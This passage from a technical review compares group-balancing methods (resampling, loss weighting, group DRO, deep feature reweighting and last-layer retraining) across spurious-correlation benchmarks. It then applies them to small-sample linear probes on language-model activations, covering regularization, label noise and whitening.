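| CRT | 76.3 | 69.6 | 65.4 | 67.8 | 74.6 | 66.1 |
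| DFR | 89.0 | 73.7 | 63.8 | 64.4 | 75.8 | 66.2 |

Weighting and resampling raised the average by about 4 points, but the gains were very uneven. CelebA and CheXpert account for 49 of the 53 points that resampling gained across the 12 datasets. Both have classes of very unequal size, so much of the gain may come from predicting the rarer class more often. On the other datasets, the effect was small and sometimes negative.

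Yang and colleagues sorted the datasets by their main problem. Existing methods helped with spurious correlations and unequal classes. They hardly helped when some attribute values were rare, and they did not help at all when the test data contained attribute values missing from the training data.

The result most relevant to linear probes comes from an experiment that tested balancing separately for the two parts of a network. On datasets with spurious correlations, balancing while training the final classifier raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points, while balancing during feature learning lowered it by 0.3. With unequal classes, the changes were +11.9 and −0.2. In these two cases, balancing only the classifier, with ordinary features, gave nearly all the benefit. When some attribute values were rare, balanced feature learning raised accuracy by 1.1 points and a balanced classifier gave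 no gain.

Yang and colleagues found that, across the trained models, higher worst-group accuracy tended to go with lower worst-class precision, where precision is the share of correct predictions among all predictions of a class. A model that finds more of the rare cases may therefore also produce more false positives.

### Text classifiers under a reversed correlation

Subsampling did best in a recent test on text. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned BERT on six datasets in which they controlled the link between the label and another attribute. In three datasets the attribute was the source of the text, such as the hospital a clinical note came from. In training, 80% of the examples from one source and 20% from the other had the positive label. The test data reversed these rates.

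Tan and colleagues tested 18 algorithms, using 16 random combinations of settings and five runs for each. Upsampling and downsampling removed the correlation between label and attribute by equalizing the number of examples in each combination of the two. LISA trains on blends of two examples, chosen to weaken the correlation. The table gives these methods' worst-group accuracy, in percent, on test data where the correlation is reversed.

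| Label and attribute | ERM | Upsampling | Downsampling | Group DRO | LISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse, hospital | 83 | 87 | 87 | 84 | 87 |
| Mortality, place of admission | 37 | 47 | 47 | 36 | 42 |
| Hate speech, source of text | 51 | 58 | 61 | 50 | 56 |
| Mortality, sex | 28 | 46 | 51 | 28 | 47 |
| Entailment, genre | 36 | 56 | 63 | 35 | 64 |
| Toxicity, mention of Black identity | 51 | 67 | 72 | 52 | 67 |
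| Average | 47.7 | 60.2 | 63.5 | 47.5 | 60.5 |

Downsampling matched or beat upsampling on all six datasets, including the small ones. On the smallest, it kept about 400 of roughly 1,000 training examples. For the three datasets with different sources, Tan and colleagues also measured how well the scores ranked positive examples above negative ones within each source, and here the lost data did hurt. The average area under the precision-recall curve was 0.73 for downsampling and 0.76 for upsampling. They did not test plain loss weighting.

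The poor result for group DRO is weak evidence against the method that Sagawa and colleagues proposed, because Tan and colleagues used whole sources as groups instead of combinations of source and label. A classifier that guesses the label from the source alone is right 80% of the time in both sources, so neither source has an unusually high loss for group DRO to reduce.

Their worst-group accuracy also seems to be the lower of the accuracies on the two sources, because it changes when they mix the same groups in different proportions. Measured on validation data with the original correlation, this metric would favor models that rely on the source. Upsampling and downsampling still improved on ERM because their training data no longer contained the correlation.

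*Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) tested resampling and group DRO on four datasets and found that they raised worst-group accuracy with some definitions of the groups and lowered it with others. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that group DRO usually corrected models more than DFR did but took longer to converge. On one artificial dataset, accuracy on the minority rose from almost zero to about half, while accuracy on the majority fell.

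### How much tuning and model selection explain

The same method can score very differently in different studies. ERM reached 63.7% on Waterbirds and 47.8% on CelebA in the tuned comparison by Sagawa and colleagues, but 85.5% and 79.7% in the one by Idrissi and colleagues. Scores for balanced sampling differed by at most 1 point between the two studies. The apparent benefit of balancing on Waterbirds shrank from 24 points to 2, almost entirely because ERM scored higher in the second study.

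Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds also varies between studies. Sagawa and colleagues reported 91.4%, Idrissi and colleagues 87.1%, and Yang and colleagues 78.6% when they gave it group labels. The hyperparameter search ranges may explain part of this variation. For image networks, Yang and colleagues searched learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.01 and did not list weight decay among the settings they searched. The best Waterbirds models that Idrissi and colleagues trained with group DRO and group-balanced sampling used a learning rate of 0.00001 and a weight decay of 1. The search by Yang and colleagues therefore left out the settings in which methods that depend on regularization had worked best.

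Tables that combine results from several papers can hide differences in how the methods were tuned. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists group DRO at 91.4% on Waterbirds and group-balanced sampling at 87.6%. The first figure matches the result from Sagawa and colleagues, and the second matches the result from Idrissi and colleagues. When Idrissi and colleagues tuned both methods the same way, balanced sampling scored half a percentage point higher than group DRO.

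Selecting models without group labels reduces worst-group accuracy less than the results of Idrissi and colleagues suggest, provided that researchers don't select by average accuracy. Yang and colleagues tested several rules for deciding when to stop training and compared each with the best possible choice, which uses worst-group accuracy on the test data. Stopping at the highest average accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by 10.2 points over the 12 datasets. Stopping at the highest worst-class accuracy, the accuracy on the class where the model does worst, lowered it by only 2.4 points. On CelebA the losses were 18.6 and 5.0 points. LaBonte and colleagues found that worst-class accuracy selected the same balancing method as worst-group accuracy on all three of their datasets.

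This rule can select a probe that relies on a shortcut. Among the 600 statements, a probe that tracks only length is right on 90% of the true statements and 90% of the false ones. Its worst-class accuracy is 90%, so the rule would select it over a probe that is right 85% of the time in every group. Worst-class accuracy can substitute for worst-group accuracy when the worst group lowers the accuracy of its whole class, but it cannot detect a shortcut that works equally well for both classes.

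| Comparison | Highest worst-group accuracy | Role of tuning and model selection |
|---|---|---|
| Idrissi and colleagues, balancing groups or classes | Group subsampling on Waterbirds; group-balanced sampling on CivilComments; group DRO on CelebA and MultiNLI | Among methods trained with group labels, only the lead on MultiNLI is statistically clear. With weak regularization, group subsampling has the highest average. |
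| LaBonte and colleagues, balancing classes | Mixture balancing on Waterbirds and CivilComments; class subsampling on CelebA | Standard settings and long training produce the collapse. Well-tuned early stopping appears to reduce it. |
| Yang and colleagues, no group labels | DFR on average; class resampling on CelebA | The search left out strong weight decay. Selection by worst-class accuracy avoids most of the cost of missing group labels. |
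| Tan and colleagues, reversed correlation | Downsampling, alone or tied, on five of six datasets; LISA on MultiNLI | Validation data with the original correlation probably favored shortcuts, which may have held back methods that left the correlation in the training data. |

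## Benchmark comparisons that retrain only the last layer

Yang and colleagues found that balancing helped when training the final classifier but not when learning features. Last-layer retraining makes use of this. The researcher trains a network as usual, freezes it, and replaces its final linear layer with one fitted on held-out data. The new layer is a linear probe for the label, so this is the benchmark setting closest to probing.

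Last-layer retraining still differs from most probing in two ways. The network has already trained on the same labels, whereas researchers usually probe for a property that the network never had to output. A probe can also read any layer, while last-layer retraining can use only the information that reaches the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that networks sometimes discard key attributes before the last layer. They selected features from all layers for the new classifier, which significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

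### Deep feature reweighting

Most studies of last-layer retraining compare their results with deep feature reweighting (DFR), which Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) introduced in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They first tested whether a biased network's features still contain the core feature. A ResNet-50 trained on a version of Waterbirds with a 95% correlation between bird type and background had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%. Its accuracy rose to 93.7% when they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey. A network trained without any minority pictures scored 38.4% on the ordinary test set and 94% on the grey one. The networks had learned the features needed to recognize the birds, but their final layers gave too much weight to the background.

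DFR therefore changes only the final layer:

1. Train the network with ERM on the full training set, without group labels.
2. Compute the last-layer features of held-out examples whose groups are known.
3. Keep the whole smallest group and a random subset of the same size from every other group.
4. Rescale each feature to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and fit a logistic regression with an L1 penalty.
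5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with ten random subsets and average the ten sets of weights.

The rescaling treats each feature separately, unlike whitening, which also removes the correlations between features. The strength of the penalty is the only setting to tune. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted the classifier on half of the validation set, used the other half to choose the penalty strength, and then refitted the classifier on the whole validation set.

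The table gives worst-group accuracy. The group DRO figures come from earlier papers, and the CivilComments figures are for the version with separate identity categories.

| Benchmark | ERM | DFR on held-out data | DFR on training data | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 90.2% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 80.7% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 71.5% | 77.7% |
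| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 58.0% | 69.9% |

DFR roughly matched group DRO except on MultiNLI, although group DRO needs group labels for the entire training set. DFR's average accuracy was 0.7 to 4.9 points lower than ERM's. The quality of the original classifier mattered surprisingly little. One Waterbirds network's worst-group accuracy rose from 24.1% to 88.0% after last-layer retraining.

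Removing the L1 penalty lowered worst-group accuracy from 92.9% to 87.7% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 86.0% on CelebA. The balanced Waterbirds subsets contain about 500 images, fewer than the 2,048 features.

Retraining the last layer on held-out data worked better than reusing the training data, especially on CelebA and CivilComments. Kirichenko and colleagues explain that a network's features for minority examples it has already fitted differ from its features for new ones. To test this, they removed the minority groups from the network's training data and used them only to refit the last layer. On CelebA, this raised worst-group accuracy from 80.7% to 89.0%. A probe could have the same problem if the network closely fitted the probe's examples during its own training.

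They also tried a network trained only on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and never on the benchmark. This is closer to ordinary probing. Balanced retraining gave 88.7% on Waterbirds but only 73.1% on CelebA, so a balanced probe can still do poorly when the features represent the target less well.

### What averaging over subsets recovers

A single balanced subset of the CelebA validation set contains all 182 blond men but only 182 of the 8,535 non-blond women. Averaging over ten subsets uses about 19% of these women in at least one fit.

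The effect on precision is larger than this percentage suggests. Suppose a group has N examples and each of K random subsets contains m of them. At a fixed w, the average of the K subset losses has variance

σ² × (1/N + (1/m − 1/N)/K),

where σ² is the variance of the loss within the group. The term 1/N is the variance that remains when every example is used, and the other term comes from the random choice of subsets, which averaging reduces by a factor of K. For the 600 statements, N is 270 and m is 30, so ten subsets estimate a majority group's loss as precisely as 150 statements would. Inserting this number in the formula for the effective sample size gives 16 / (2/150 + 2/30) = 200.

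| Dataset | One balanced subset | Average of ten subsets | Loss weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 statements | 120 | 200 | 216 |
| Waterbirds validation set | 532 | 784 | 828 |
| CelebA validation set | 728 | 2,086 | 2,631 |

Averaging over ten subsets therefore recovers most of the precision lost by using only one. This calculation is only a rough guide for DFR, which averages fitted weights instead of losses. Every fit also uses the same minority examples, so averaging cannot remove the errors they cause.

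Averaging over several subsets helped most on CelebA, where a single subset discards the most data. Kirichenko and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 85% with one subset and 88.6% with three, and further subsets added little. *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* reports an increase from 84.1% to 87.3% with ten subsets, while the standard deviation between runs fell from 3.3 to 0.5 points. On Waterbirds, CivilComments and CMNIST, mean worst-group accuracy changed by less than 0.4 points.

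In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) varied the number of minority examples used for retraining while keeping the total constant. On CelebA, they started with 92 pictures from each group. Replacing 69 of the blond men with blond women left 23 blond men and kept the classes equal in size. Across the four benchmarks, a quarter of the worst-group data gave on average 67% of the full improvement over ERM. Much of this improvement came from balancing the classes, particularly on CelebA and CivilComments, so the result does not show that 23 examples are enough to remove a spurious correlation.

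### Why retraining helps

LaBonte and colleagues also reported a "free lunch" from splitting the training data at random. They trained a network on one part and retrained its last layer on the other, using class-balanced sampling both times. Compared with class-balanced training on all the data, this raised worst-group accuracy from 60.2% to 77.9% on CivilComments, from 66.3% to 73.0% on CelebA and from 72.6% to 77.4% on Waterbirds, but lowered it from 67.4% to 63.0% on MultiNLI. The gains were puzzling because both parts had the same group imbalance.

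Hill and colleagues first suspected neural collapse, in which the features of all training examples in a class converge to the class mean late in training. Majority examples dominate this mean, so the final layer might be biased towards them. The features of held-out examples would not collapse, so gradient descent on them might approach a max-margin classifier that relies less on the spurious feature.

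The evidence supported neither part of this explanation. Hill and colleagues measured the spread of features within classes relative to the spread between class means, a ratio that goes to zero under neural collapse. It stayed well above zero on all four benchmarks, even after more than three times the usual number of training steps, and its values on training and held-out data were within a factor of ten of each other. The retrained layer had still not come close to the max-margin classifier after ten times the usual number of steps, as the 1/ln t rate would suggest.

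They then checked whether a group's smallest margin on the held-out data predicted its test accuracy. The correlations ranged from −0.14 to 0.53. This check is less convincing than the others because they used only three random starts and left out misclassified examples when finding the smallest margin.

Group balance explained the results better. Hill and colleagues varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately in the network's training data and in the held-out data. They kept the amount of data constant at each stage and the classes equal in size. To make the comparison fair, they added the held-out examples to the training data of the networks they did not retrain.

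Retraining clearly helped only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data, and it did harm when they were less balanced. A retrained network had similar worst-group accuracy to one trained from the start at the held-out data's ratio. The correlation between accuracies with and without retraining averaged more than 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments, but about 0.75 on CelebA and 0.80 on MultiNLI. A Swin Transformer, a different type of image network, gave similar results on Waterbirds and CelebA.

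On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the ratio of group sizes approached 1. Hill and colleagues link this to earlier findings that learned weights favored the majority groups on that dataset. Equal groups are therefore a reasonable default but not always best.

These results explain much of the "free lunch" from retraining the last layer. On CelebA and CivilComments, class-balanced sampling had made the baseline network worse, and retraining the last layer reversed this. Retraining with balanced classes roughly matched the best class-balanced network, whichever class-balancing method the original network had used. Without any balancing, retraining did no better than ERM. For Waterbirds, Hill and colleagues point out that the usual held-out data come from the validation set, where each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. This does not explain the gain of about 5 points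 that LaBonte and colleagues measured when they split only the training set, although that figure was the best of four splits.

### Methods that need fewer group labels

The next table shows how much of DFR's benefit class balancing alone can provide. LaBonte and colleagues retrained the last layer on half of each validation set with a fixed L2 penalty, and compared balanced sampling with a single balanced subset. The CivilComments figures are for the four groups used in most of the other studies, so they are not comparable with the DFR scores in the previous table.

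| Retraining data | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 88.0% | 41.9% | 57.6% | 64.6% |
| Class-balanced sampling | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| Class subsampling | 92.1% | 74.6% | 80.2% | 64.5% |
| Group-balanced sampling | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |
| Group subsampling | 91.6% | 88.1% | 79.2% | 68.3% |

On Waterbirds and CivilComments, class balancing did as well as group balancing. On CelebA it closed about 70% of the gap, and on MultiNLI it had no effect. When the classes are already equal in size, as they are in MultiNLI and the 600 statements, a researcher needs some other way to find the minority examples.

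Automatic feature reweighting (AFR), proposed by Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, finds them through the errors of the original classifier. It retrains the last layer with a weighted loss in which example i has a weight proportional to

β e^(−γp),

where p is the probability that the ERM network gave to the correct label, β is one divided by the size of the example's class, and γ is a setting to tune. When γ is zero, only the class weights remain. Larger values shift the weight towards examples that the network got wrong.

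Suppose a probe for the 600 statements tracks only length and gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on every majority statement and 0.1 on every minority statement. With γ = 2.75, AFR gives each minority statement e^(2.75 × 0.8) ≈ 9 times the weight of a majority one. Group balancing would give the same ratio, but here nobody has labelled the statements by length. In real data, AFR's weights match those of group balancing less closely, because AFR also gives large weights to mislabelled statements and to statements that are hard for other reasons.

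LaBonte and colleagues select examples by disagreement between models instead of by errors. Their method, selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), compares the final network with a copy saved early in training and picks the held-out examples on which their predictions differ most. It then finetunes the existing last layer on these examples, with balanced classes. Only the selected examples need class labels.

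A simple model shows why disagreement should pick out minority examples. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of a core and a spurious feature, and the two networks differ only in how they divide a fixed total weight between them. Moving weight δ from one feature to the other changes the score by δ times the difference between the features. The features have the same sign on majority examples and opposite signs on minority examples, so their difference is small for the majority and large for the minority. This holds whichever network relies more on the spurious feature.

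SELF reached 93.0% on Waterbirds, 83.9% on CelebA, 79.1% on CivilComments and 70.7% on MultiNLI, mostly close to the results of group-balanced retraining. Adjusting the last layer on randomly chosen examples gave 91.1%, 80.2%, 80.5% and 65.0%, in the same order. SELF's selection of examples clearly helped only on MultiNLI. It may also have helped on CelebA, but the random version's results there varied by 6.4 points between runs. LaBonte and colleagues concluded that group balance was unlikely to be the whole explanation.

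Selecting the most badly misclassified examples worked well on MultiNLI but gave only 62.7% on CivilComments, where the adjusted layer classified fewer than 1% of the selected examples correctly. This suggests that many of them were mislabelled or could not be fitted with the existing features.

Hill and colleagues interpret AFR and class-balanced retraining as implicit group balancing, since both make the held-out data behave as if the groups were more equal. They expect DFR to be roughly the upper limit for such methods. These methods reduce the need for group labels but do not eliminate it. SELF, for example, used a small validation set with group labels to choose its settings. However, it kept more of its accuracy than DFR when LaBonte and colleagues cut the number of group labels to as little as 1% of the original, which left 6 labelled images on Waterbirds and 99 on CelebA.

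### Wrong group labels

Group balancing also depends on correct labels for the spurious attribute. *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* calculates what happens when a share p of these labels is wrong. Let each of two minority groups have a true share π of the data, with equal classes. Its apparent share is then

π′ = (1 − p)π + p(1/2 − π),

because some majority examples move into it. After subsampling to equalize the apparent groups, its true share is

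(1 − p)π / (4π′) + pπ / (4(1/2 − π′)).

For the 600 statements, π is 5%. Subsampling with correct labels raises this share to 25%. The share rises to only 17% when 5% of the labels are wrong, 13% when 10% are wrong, and 8% when 20% are wrong. At p = 50%, the labels carry no information and the share stays at 5%. Loss weighting has the same problem because it also gives mislabelled majority statements the large weight meant for minority statements.

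The study then randomly changed attribute labels in the held-out data and refitted the last layer with an L1 penalty. The table gives worst-group accuracy for single subsets and for loss weighting.

| Wrong labels | CelebA, subsampling | CelebA, weighting | MultiNLI, subsampling | MultiNLI, weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 86.1% | 86.1% | 73.2% | 74.3% |
| 5% | 84.1% | 82.6% | 68.0% | 69.2% |
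| 10% | 83.0% | 82.4% | 65.9% | 66.2% |
| 20% | 78.8% | 78.7% | 65.3% | 65.9% |

On MultiNLI, making 10% of the group labels wrong removed nearly all the benefit over retraining without balancing, which gave 65.4%. On CelebA, making 20% wrong lowered accuracy by about 7 points, but it stayed far above the 44.3% reached without balancing, partly because the class labels were still correct. In half of the CelebA validation set, a 5% error rate moves about 72 blond women into the group of blond men, which then has only about 86 correctly labelled members.

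The same errors had almost no effect on Waterbirds, where the held-out backgrounds are already balanced within each class, or on CivilComments, where the imbalance between the attribute values is milder. Every method was tuned on a validation set with correct group labels. The losses could be larger if those labels also contained errors.

When group labels are unreliable, ignoring them can work better than using them. The study's own method fits a strongly penalized classifier, treats the examples it misclassifies as the minority, and gives them more weight in a second fit. It reached 83.5% on CelebA and 68.5% on MultiNLI regardless of how many group labels were wrong. On CelebA, it beat loss weighting once 5% of the labels were wrong and subsampling once 10% were.

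### Why subsampling won on CelebA

Hill and colleagues also ran DFR with each of the three balancing methods. On CelebA, subsampling consistently gave higher worst-group accuracy than balanced sampling or loss weighting, however they had balanced the classes when training the original network. This seems to conflict with the theory for limited data. With half of the validation set, group subsampling keeps 364 images, while loss weighting has an effective sample size of about 1,316.

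Hill and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they balanced groups while training whole networks. With either balanced sampling or loss weighting, worst-group accuracy collapsed during training on CelebA and CivilComments. With loss weighting, it also collapsed on MultiNLI and declined slightly on Waterbirds. Subsampling avoided these collapses. Hill and colleagues suggest that on MultiNLI, large weights amplify noise in the minority examples.

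Retraining only the last layer cannot damage the features, so something else must explain the CelebA result. Comparing the available studies points to regularization.

| Study | How it fitted the last layer | Subsampling | Balanced sampling | Loss weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill and colleagues | gradient descent, no penalty | highest | lower | lower |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | L1 penalty and averaging for subsampling; a short run of gradient descent for sampling | 88.3% | 67.7% | – |
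| LaBonte and colleagues | gradient descent, fixed L2 penalty | 88.1% | 87.0% | – |
| *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* | tuned L1 penalty, single subsets | 86.1% | – | 86.1% |
| Welfert and colleagues | strong L1 penalty | 80.7% | – | 78.3% |

Kirichenko and colleagues cite their 20-point gap as evidence for subsampling, but they also changed the penalty, the optimizer and the averaging. When both methods use an L1 or L2 penalty, the differences are at most 2.4 points. The CelebA test set contains only 180 blond men, so at an accuracy of 87% the standard error from the choice of test pictures alone is about 2.5 points.

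The amount of data is unlikely to be the reason, because Hill and colleagues, LaBonte and colleagues and the label-noise study all used half of the CelebA validation set. All three also used a logistic loss and a ResNet-50, which has 2,048 features in its last layer. The clearest remaining difference is that Hill and colleagues used no penalty.

This would plausibly favor subsampling because loss weighting lets the classifier overfit small groups more than large ones, though this is an inference that none of these studies tested. The group of 91 blond men and the group of about 4,270 non-blond women each carry a quarter of the weighted loss. An unpenalized classifier with 2,048 features can fit the 91 men much more closely than it will fit new ones, but it cannot overfit the women to the same degree. The training loss then looks balanced across groups even though the test accuracy is not.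 Subsampling leaves 91 pictures in every group, so the classifier overfits all four about equally. The effective sample size does not capture this asymmetry. Stromberg and colleagues' formula for the best weight corrects a similar asymmetry between classes.

Training time may have contributed. Hill and colleagues retrained the last layer for as many epochs as the original network, which was 20 on CelebA. If an epoch was one pass over the data in use, subsampling took about 1/27 as many steps as weighting all 9,934 pictures, and stopping early acts like a penalty. An experiment on these features that varied only the penalty and kept the number of steps constant could separate the two explanations.

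On the text benchmarks, the small differences instead favor methods that use all the data. With an L2 penalty, LaBonte and colleagues found that group-balanced sampling beat a single balanced subset by 2.5 points on MultiNLI and 2.6 on CivilComments. With an L1 penalty and correct labels, loss weighting was ahead by 1.1 and 0.4 points in the label-noise study. Using all the data may bring a small advantage once a penalty limits overfitting, as the theory for limited data predicts. However, LaBonte and colleagues' figures come from only three runs each.

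## Linear probes on small training sets

Last-layer retraining can often use thousands of labelled examples, but researchers usually have fewer for probes on language models. They may have a few hundred statements, while one layer of a mid-sized model supplies 2,000 to 4,000 features for each. A linear probe can nearly always separate the classes in such data perfectly, so how researchers fit the probe can matter as much as how they balance the data.

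### The difference in means

The simplest probe needs no optimization. Its direction w is the mean feature vector of the true statements minus that of the false ones, and its threshold lies midway between the two means. Suppose that truth and length shift the features additively, so that a statement's features are

h = c + yt/2 + aℓ/2 + noise.

Here y is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and a is +1 for long statements and −1 for short ones. Truth causes the shift t, and length causes the shift ℓ. The noise is independent across statements and has variance σ² in each feature.

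Of the 300 true statements, 270 are long and 30 are short, so a averages 0.8 and their mean is c + t/2 + 0.4ℓ. The mean of the false statements is c − t/2 − 0.4ℓ. The difference is t + 0.8ℓ, so the probe's direction contains 80% of the length shift. With equal group weights, a averages zero in both classes, so the expected difference is t, and subsampling gives the same expected direction.

This derivation holds for any number of features. A mean depends on the weights whether or not the data are separable. The balanced direction is also the average of the true-minus-false difference among long statements and the same difference among short ones. If truth shifts long and short statements differently, the probe uses the average of the two shifts.

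Subsampling leaves more noise in w than weighting does. With equal group weights, each class mean is the average of a mean over 270 statements and a mean over 30, so its variance is (σ²/270 + σ²/30)/4 ≈ 0.0093σ². After subsampling, each class mean is taken over 60 statements and has variance σ²/60 ≈ 0.0167σ². This is 1.8 times as large, matching the ratio of the effective sample sizes, 216 for weighting and 120 for subsampling.

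The table shows the resulting accuracy when t and ℓ are orthogonal and both have length 6σ. A probe that used the exact t would classify 99.9% of statements correctly in every group.

| Method | Length shift in w | Variance of each class mean | Worst-group accuracy, 4,000 features | Worst-group accuracy, 50 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 0.8ℓ | 0.0033σ² | 65% | 68% |
| Equal group weights | none | 0.0093σ² | 96% | 99.8% |
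| Subsampling | none | 0.0167σ² | 92% | 99.8% |

With 4,000 equally noisy features, errors in the class means add 4,000 × 2 × 0.0093σ² ≈ 74σ² to the squared length of w under weighting and 133σ² under subsampling, compared with 36σ² from t. These errors spread out the scores without moving true and false statements farther apart. With 50 features, the errors hardly matter. Real activations have thousands of features but usually vary mostly along far fewer directions, so the advantage of weighting is probably larger than with 50 equally noisy features and smaller than with 4,000.

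Without balancing, the probe misclassifies most minority statements if length affects the features strongly enough that ℓ is more than about 12% longer than t.

The score can still depend on length after ℓ is removed from the direction. A change from short to long moves the score by w·ℓ, which is t·ℓ for the balanced direction. If the cosine between t and ℓ were 0.3 instead of zero, worst-group accuracy with equal weights and 4,000 features would fall from 96% to about 89%. Logistic regression can compensate by tilting w away from ℓ, but the difference in means cannot.

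The effect of weighting on logistic regression depends on the strength of its L2 penalty. Under a very strong penalty, w stays so short that each statement affects it in proportion to that statement's weight, and its direction is the weighted difference in means. Under a very weak penalty, w approaches the max-margin classifier, so weighting the 600 statements has little effect. Subsampling still removes the correlation, but it leaves only 120 examples. The difference in means avoids this trade-off, because weighting removes the correlation and uses all the data.

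A drawback of the difference-in-means probe is that it treats all directions alike, even if some are much noisier than others. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compared it with logistic regression on four language models, using medical questions phrased in several styles. The two probes had similar AUC (the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one) on every style except "note", where difference in means did better on all four models, by 0.07 on average. This suggests that the simpler probe can hold up well when the data change, but the comparison did not involve group balancing.

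### Why the same penalty setting is not the same penalty

The regularization penalty alone can distort a comparison of balancing methods. Scikit-learn's logistic regression minimizes the sum of the losses plus ‖w‖²/(2C), where C is set by the researcher. The sum grows with the number of examples but the penalty does not, so cutting 600 statements to 120 without changing C makes the penalty five times stronger relative to the loss. The resulting probe differs from one trained with weights on all 600 statements in both balance and regularization.

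Any change in the total weight of the data has the same effect. The table shows the penalty per unit of average loss when C = 1, and the value of C that would keep that ratio constant.

| Training data | Total weight | Relative penalty at C = 1 | C for an equal penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 600 statements, weights averaging 1 | 600 | 0.0017 | 1 |
| Group subsample | 120 | 0.0083 | 5 |
| Minority statements copied until every group has 270 | 1,080 | 0.0009 | 0.56 |
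| All 600 statements, weights of 1/n_g without rescaling | 4 | 0.25 | 150 |

The last row shows an easy mistake. Weights of 1/30 and 1/270 have the right ratio, but they add up to 4 across all examples instead of 600, which makes the penalty 150 times stronger. A strong penalty also preserves the effect of the weights, so the mistake could make weighting look more reliable than it is at the stated value of C.

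*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) defines the penalty relative to the average loss, which makes its values comparable across sample sizes. Using the same penalty for every method may still be unfair, because subsampling raises the number of features per example fivefold, which calls for more regularization, while weighting needs a penalty strong enough for the example weights to matter. A fair comparison tunes the penalty separately for each method.

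The validation data for this tuning must include the minority groups, and the criterion must give them enough weight. Average accuracy on the original mix gives them only 10%. The mean or the minimum of the four group accuracies avoids this problem but is noisy. If the researcher sets aside a fifth of the 600 statements, the validation set contains only six short true ones, and a single error changes that group's accuracy by 17 percentage points. Cross-validation that splits each group evenly across the folds uses all 30 short true statements for validation. Even then, an accuracy of 80% on that group has a standard error of about 7 points. The researcher should subsample only the training folds, so that the validation folds keep all their examples.

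Small validation sets also produce ties. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that most of their probing methods reached a perfect validation AUC when training sets were very small, so their tie-breaking rule often decided which method they used. Holstege and colleagues break exact ties by choosing the larger penalty, which is a sensible default for a weighted probe. The average loss over the groups can also separate settings with the same accuracy.

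### Whitening the features

An L2 penalty treats all coefficients alike, so it favors high-variance directions, which need smaller coefficients to have the same effect on the score. Suppose one direction of the features has a standard deviation of 5 and another has a standard deviation of 1. For a change of one standard deviation to move the score by 1, the probe needs a coefficient of 0.2 on the first direction and 1 on the second. The penalty is proportional to the squared coefficients, 0.04 and 1, so it is 25 times smaller for the high-variance direction. If length causes most of the variance in the activations, the penalty favors a probe that relies on length.

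Holstege and colleagues show that the max-margin classifier also relies more on high-variance directions, so weakening the penalty does not remove this bias. They propose whitening, which gives every direction the same variance. Standardizing each feature separately is not enough, because correlated features can still combine into a high-variance direction. Whitening requires no group labels or knowledge of which attribute is spurious.

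Whitening is harder with few examples. When the number of features is close to the number of examples, some directions have almost no variance in the training data, and whitening magnifies them until the probe can use them to memorize examples. In simulations with 1,000 examples, plain whitening did poorly when there were about as many noise features as examples. Holstege and colleagues therefore use a covariance estimate that corrects each variance for the small sample. With this estimate, whitening beat ordinary logistic regression by a wide margin even when noise features outnumbered examples.

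Their theorem also shows what whitening leaves in place. It covers one core and one spurious feature plus more noise features than examples. Let ρ be the correlation between label and attribute, which is 0.8 when they match in 90% of the examples, and let s² be the noise variance of the core and spurious features when their centers are at +1 and −1. After whitening, flipping the attribute moves the score by

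ρs² / (1 + s² − ρ²)

times as much as flipping the label. The scale of the spurious feature drops out. With s = 0.1, as in their simulations, the ratio is about 2%. With s = 1 it is 59%, because a noisy core feature leaves the probe with a reason to use the correlated attribute. Only a lower correlation fixes that, which is the job of balancing.

The proof also links the max-margin classifier to the simpler probe. When the classes are equal in size and there are more features than examples, the max-margin direction on whitened data is parallel to the difference between the two whitened class means.

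Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 for Waterbirds and CelebA and BERT for MultiNLI, then fitted an L2-penalized logistic regression on the final features. They weighted the classes equally on the two image datasets but did not balance groups. On Waterbirds, whitening the features gave worst-group accuracy 13.5 points higher than leaving them unprocessed and 23.6 points higher than standardizing them. Standardization, a routine step before probing, therefore lowered accuracy by about 10 points. Whitening also helped significantly on CelebA.

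On MultiNLI, whitening also made the classifier rely less on high-variance directions, but it did not significantly change worst-group accuracy. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not be a high-variance feature and that a classifier may need it for the task. Whitening helps when the spurious attribute has more variance than the core feature, but could do harm when it has less. A researcher probing for truth would have to find out which of the two has more variance.

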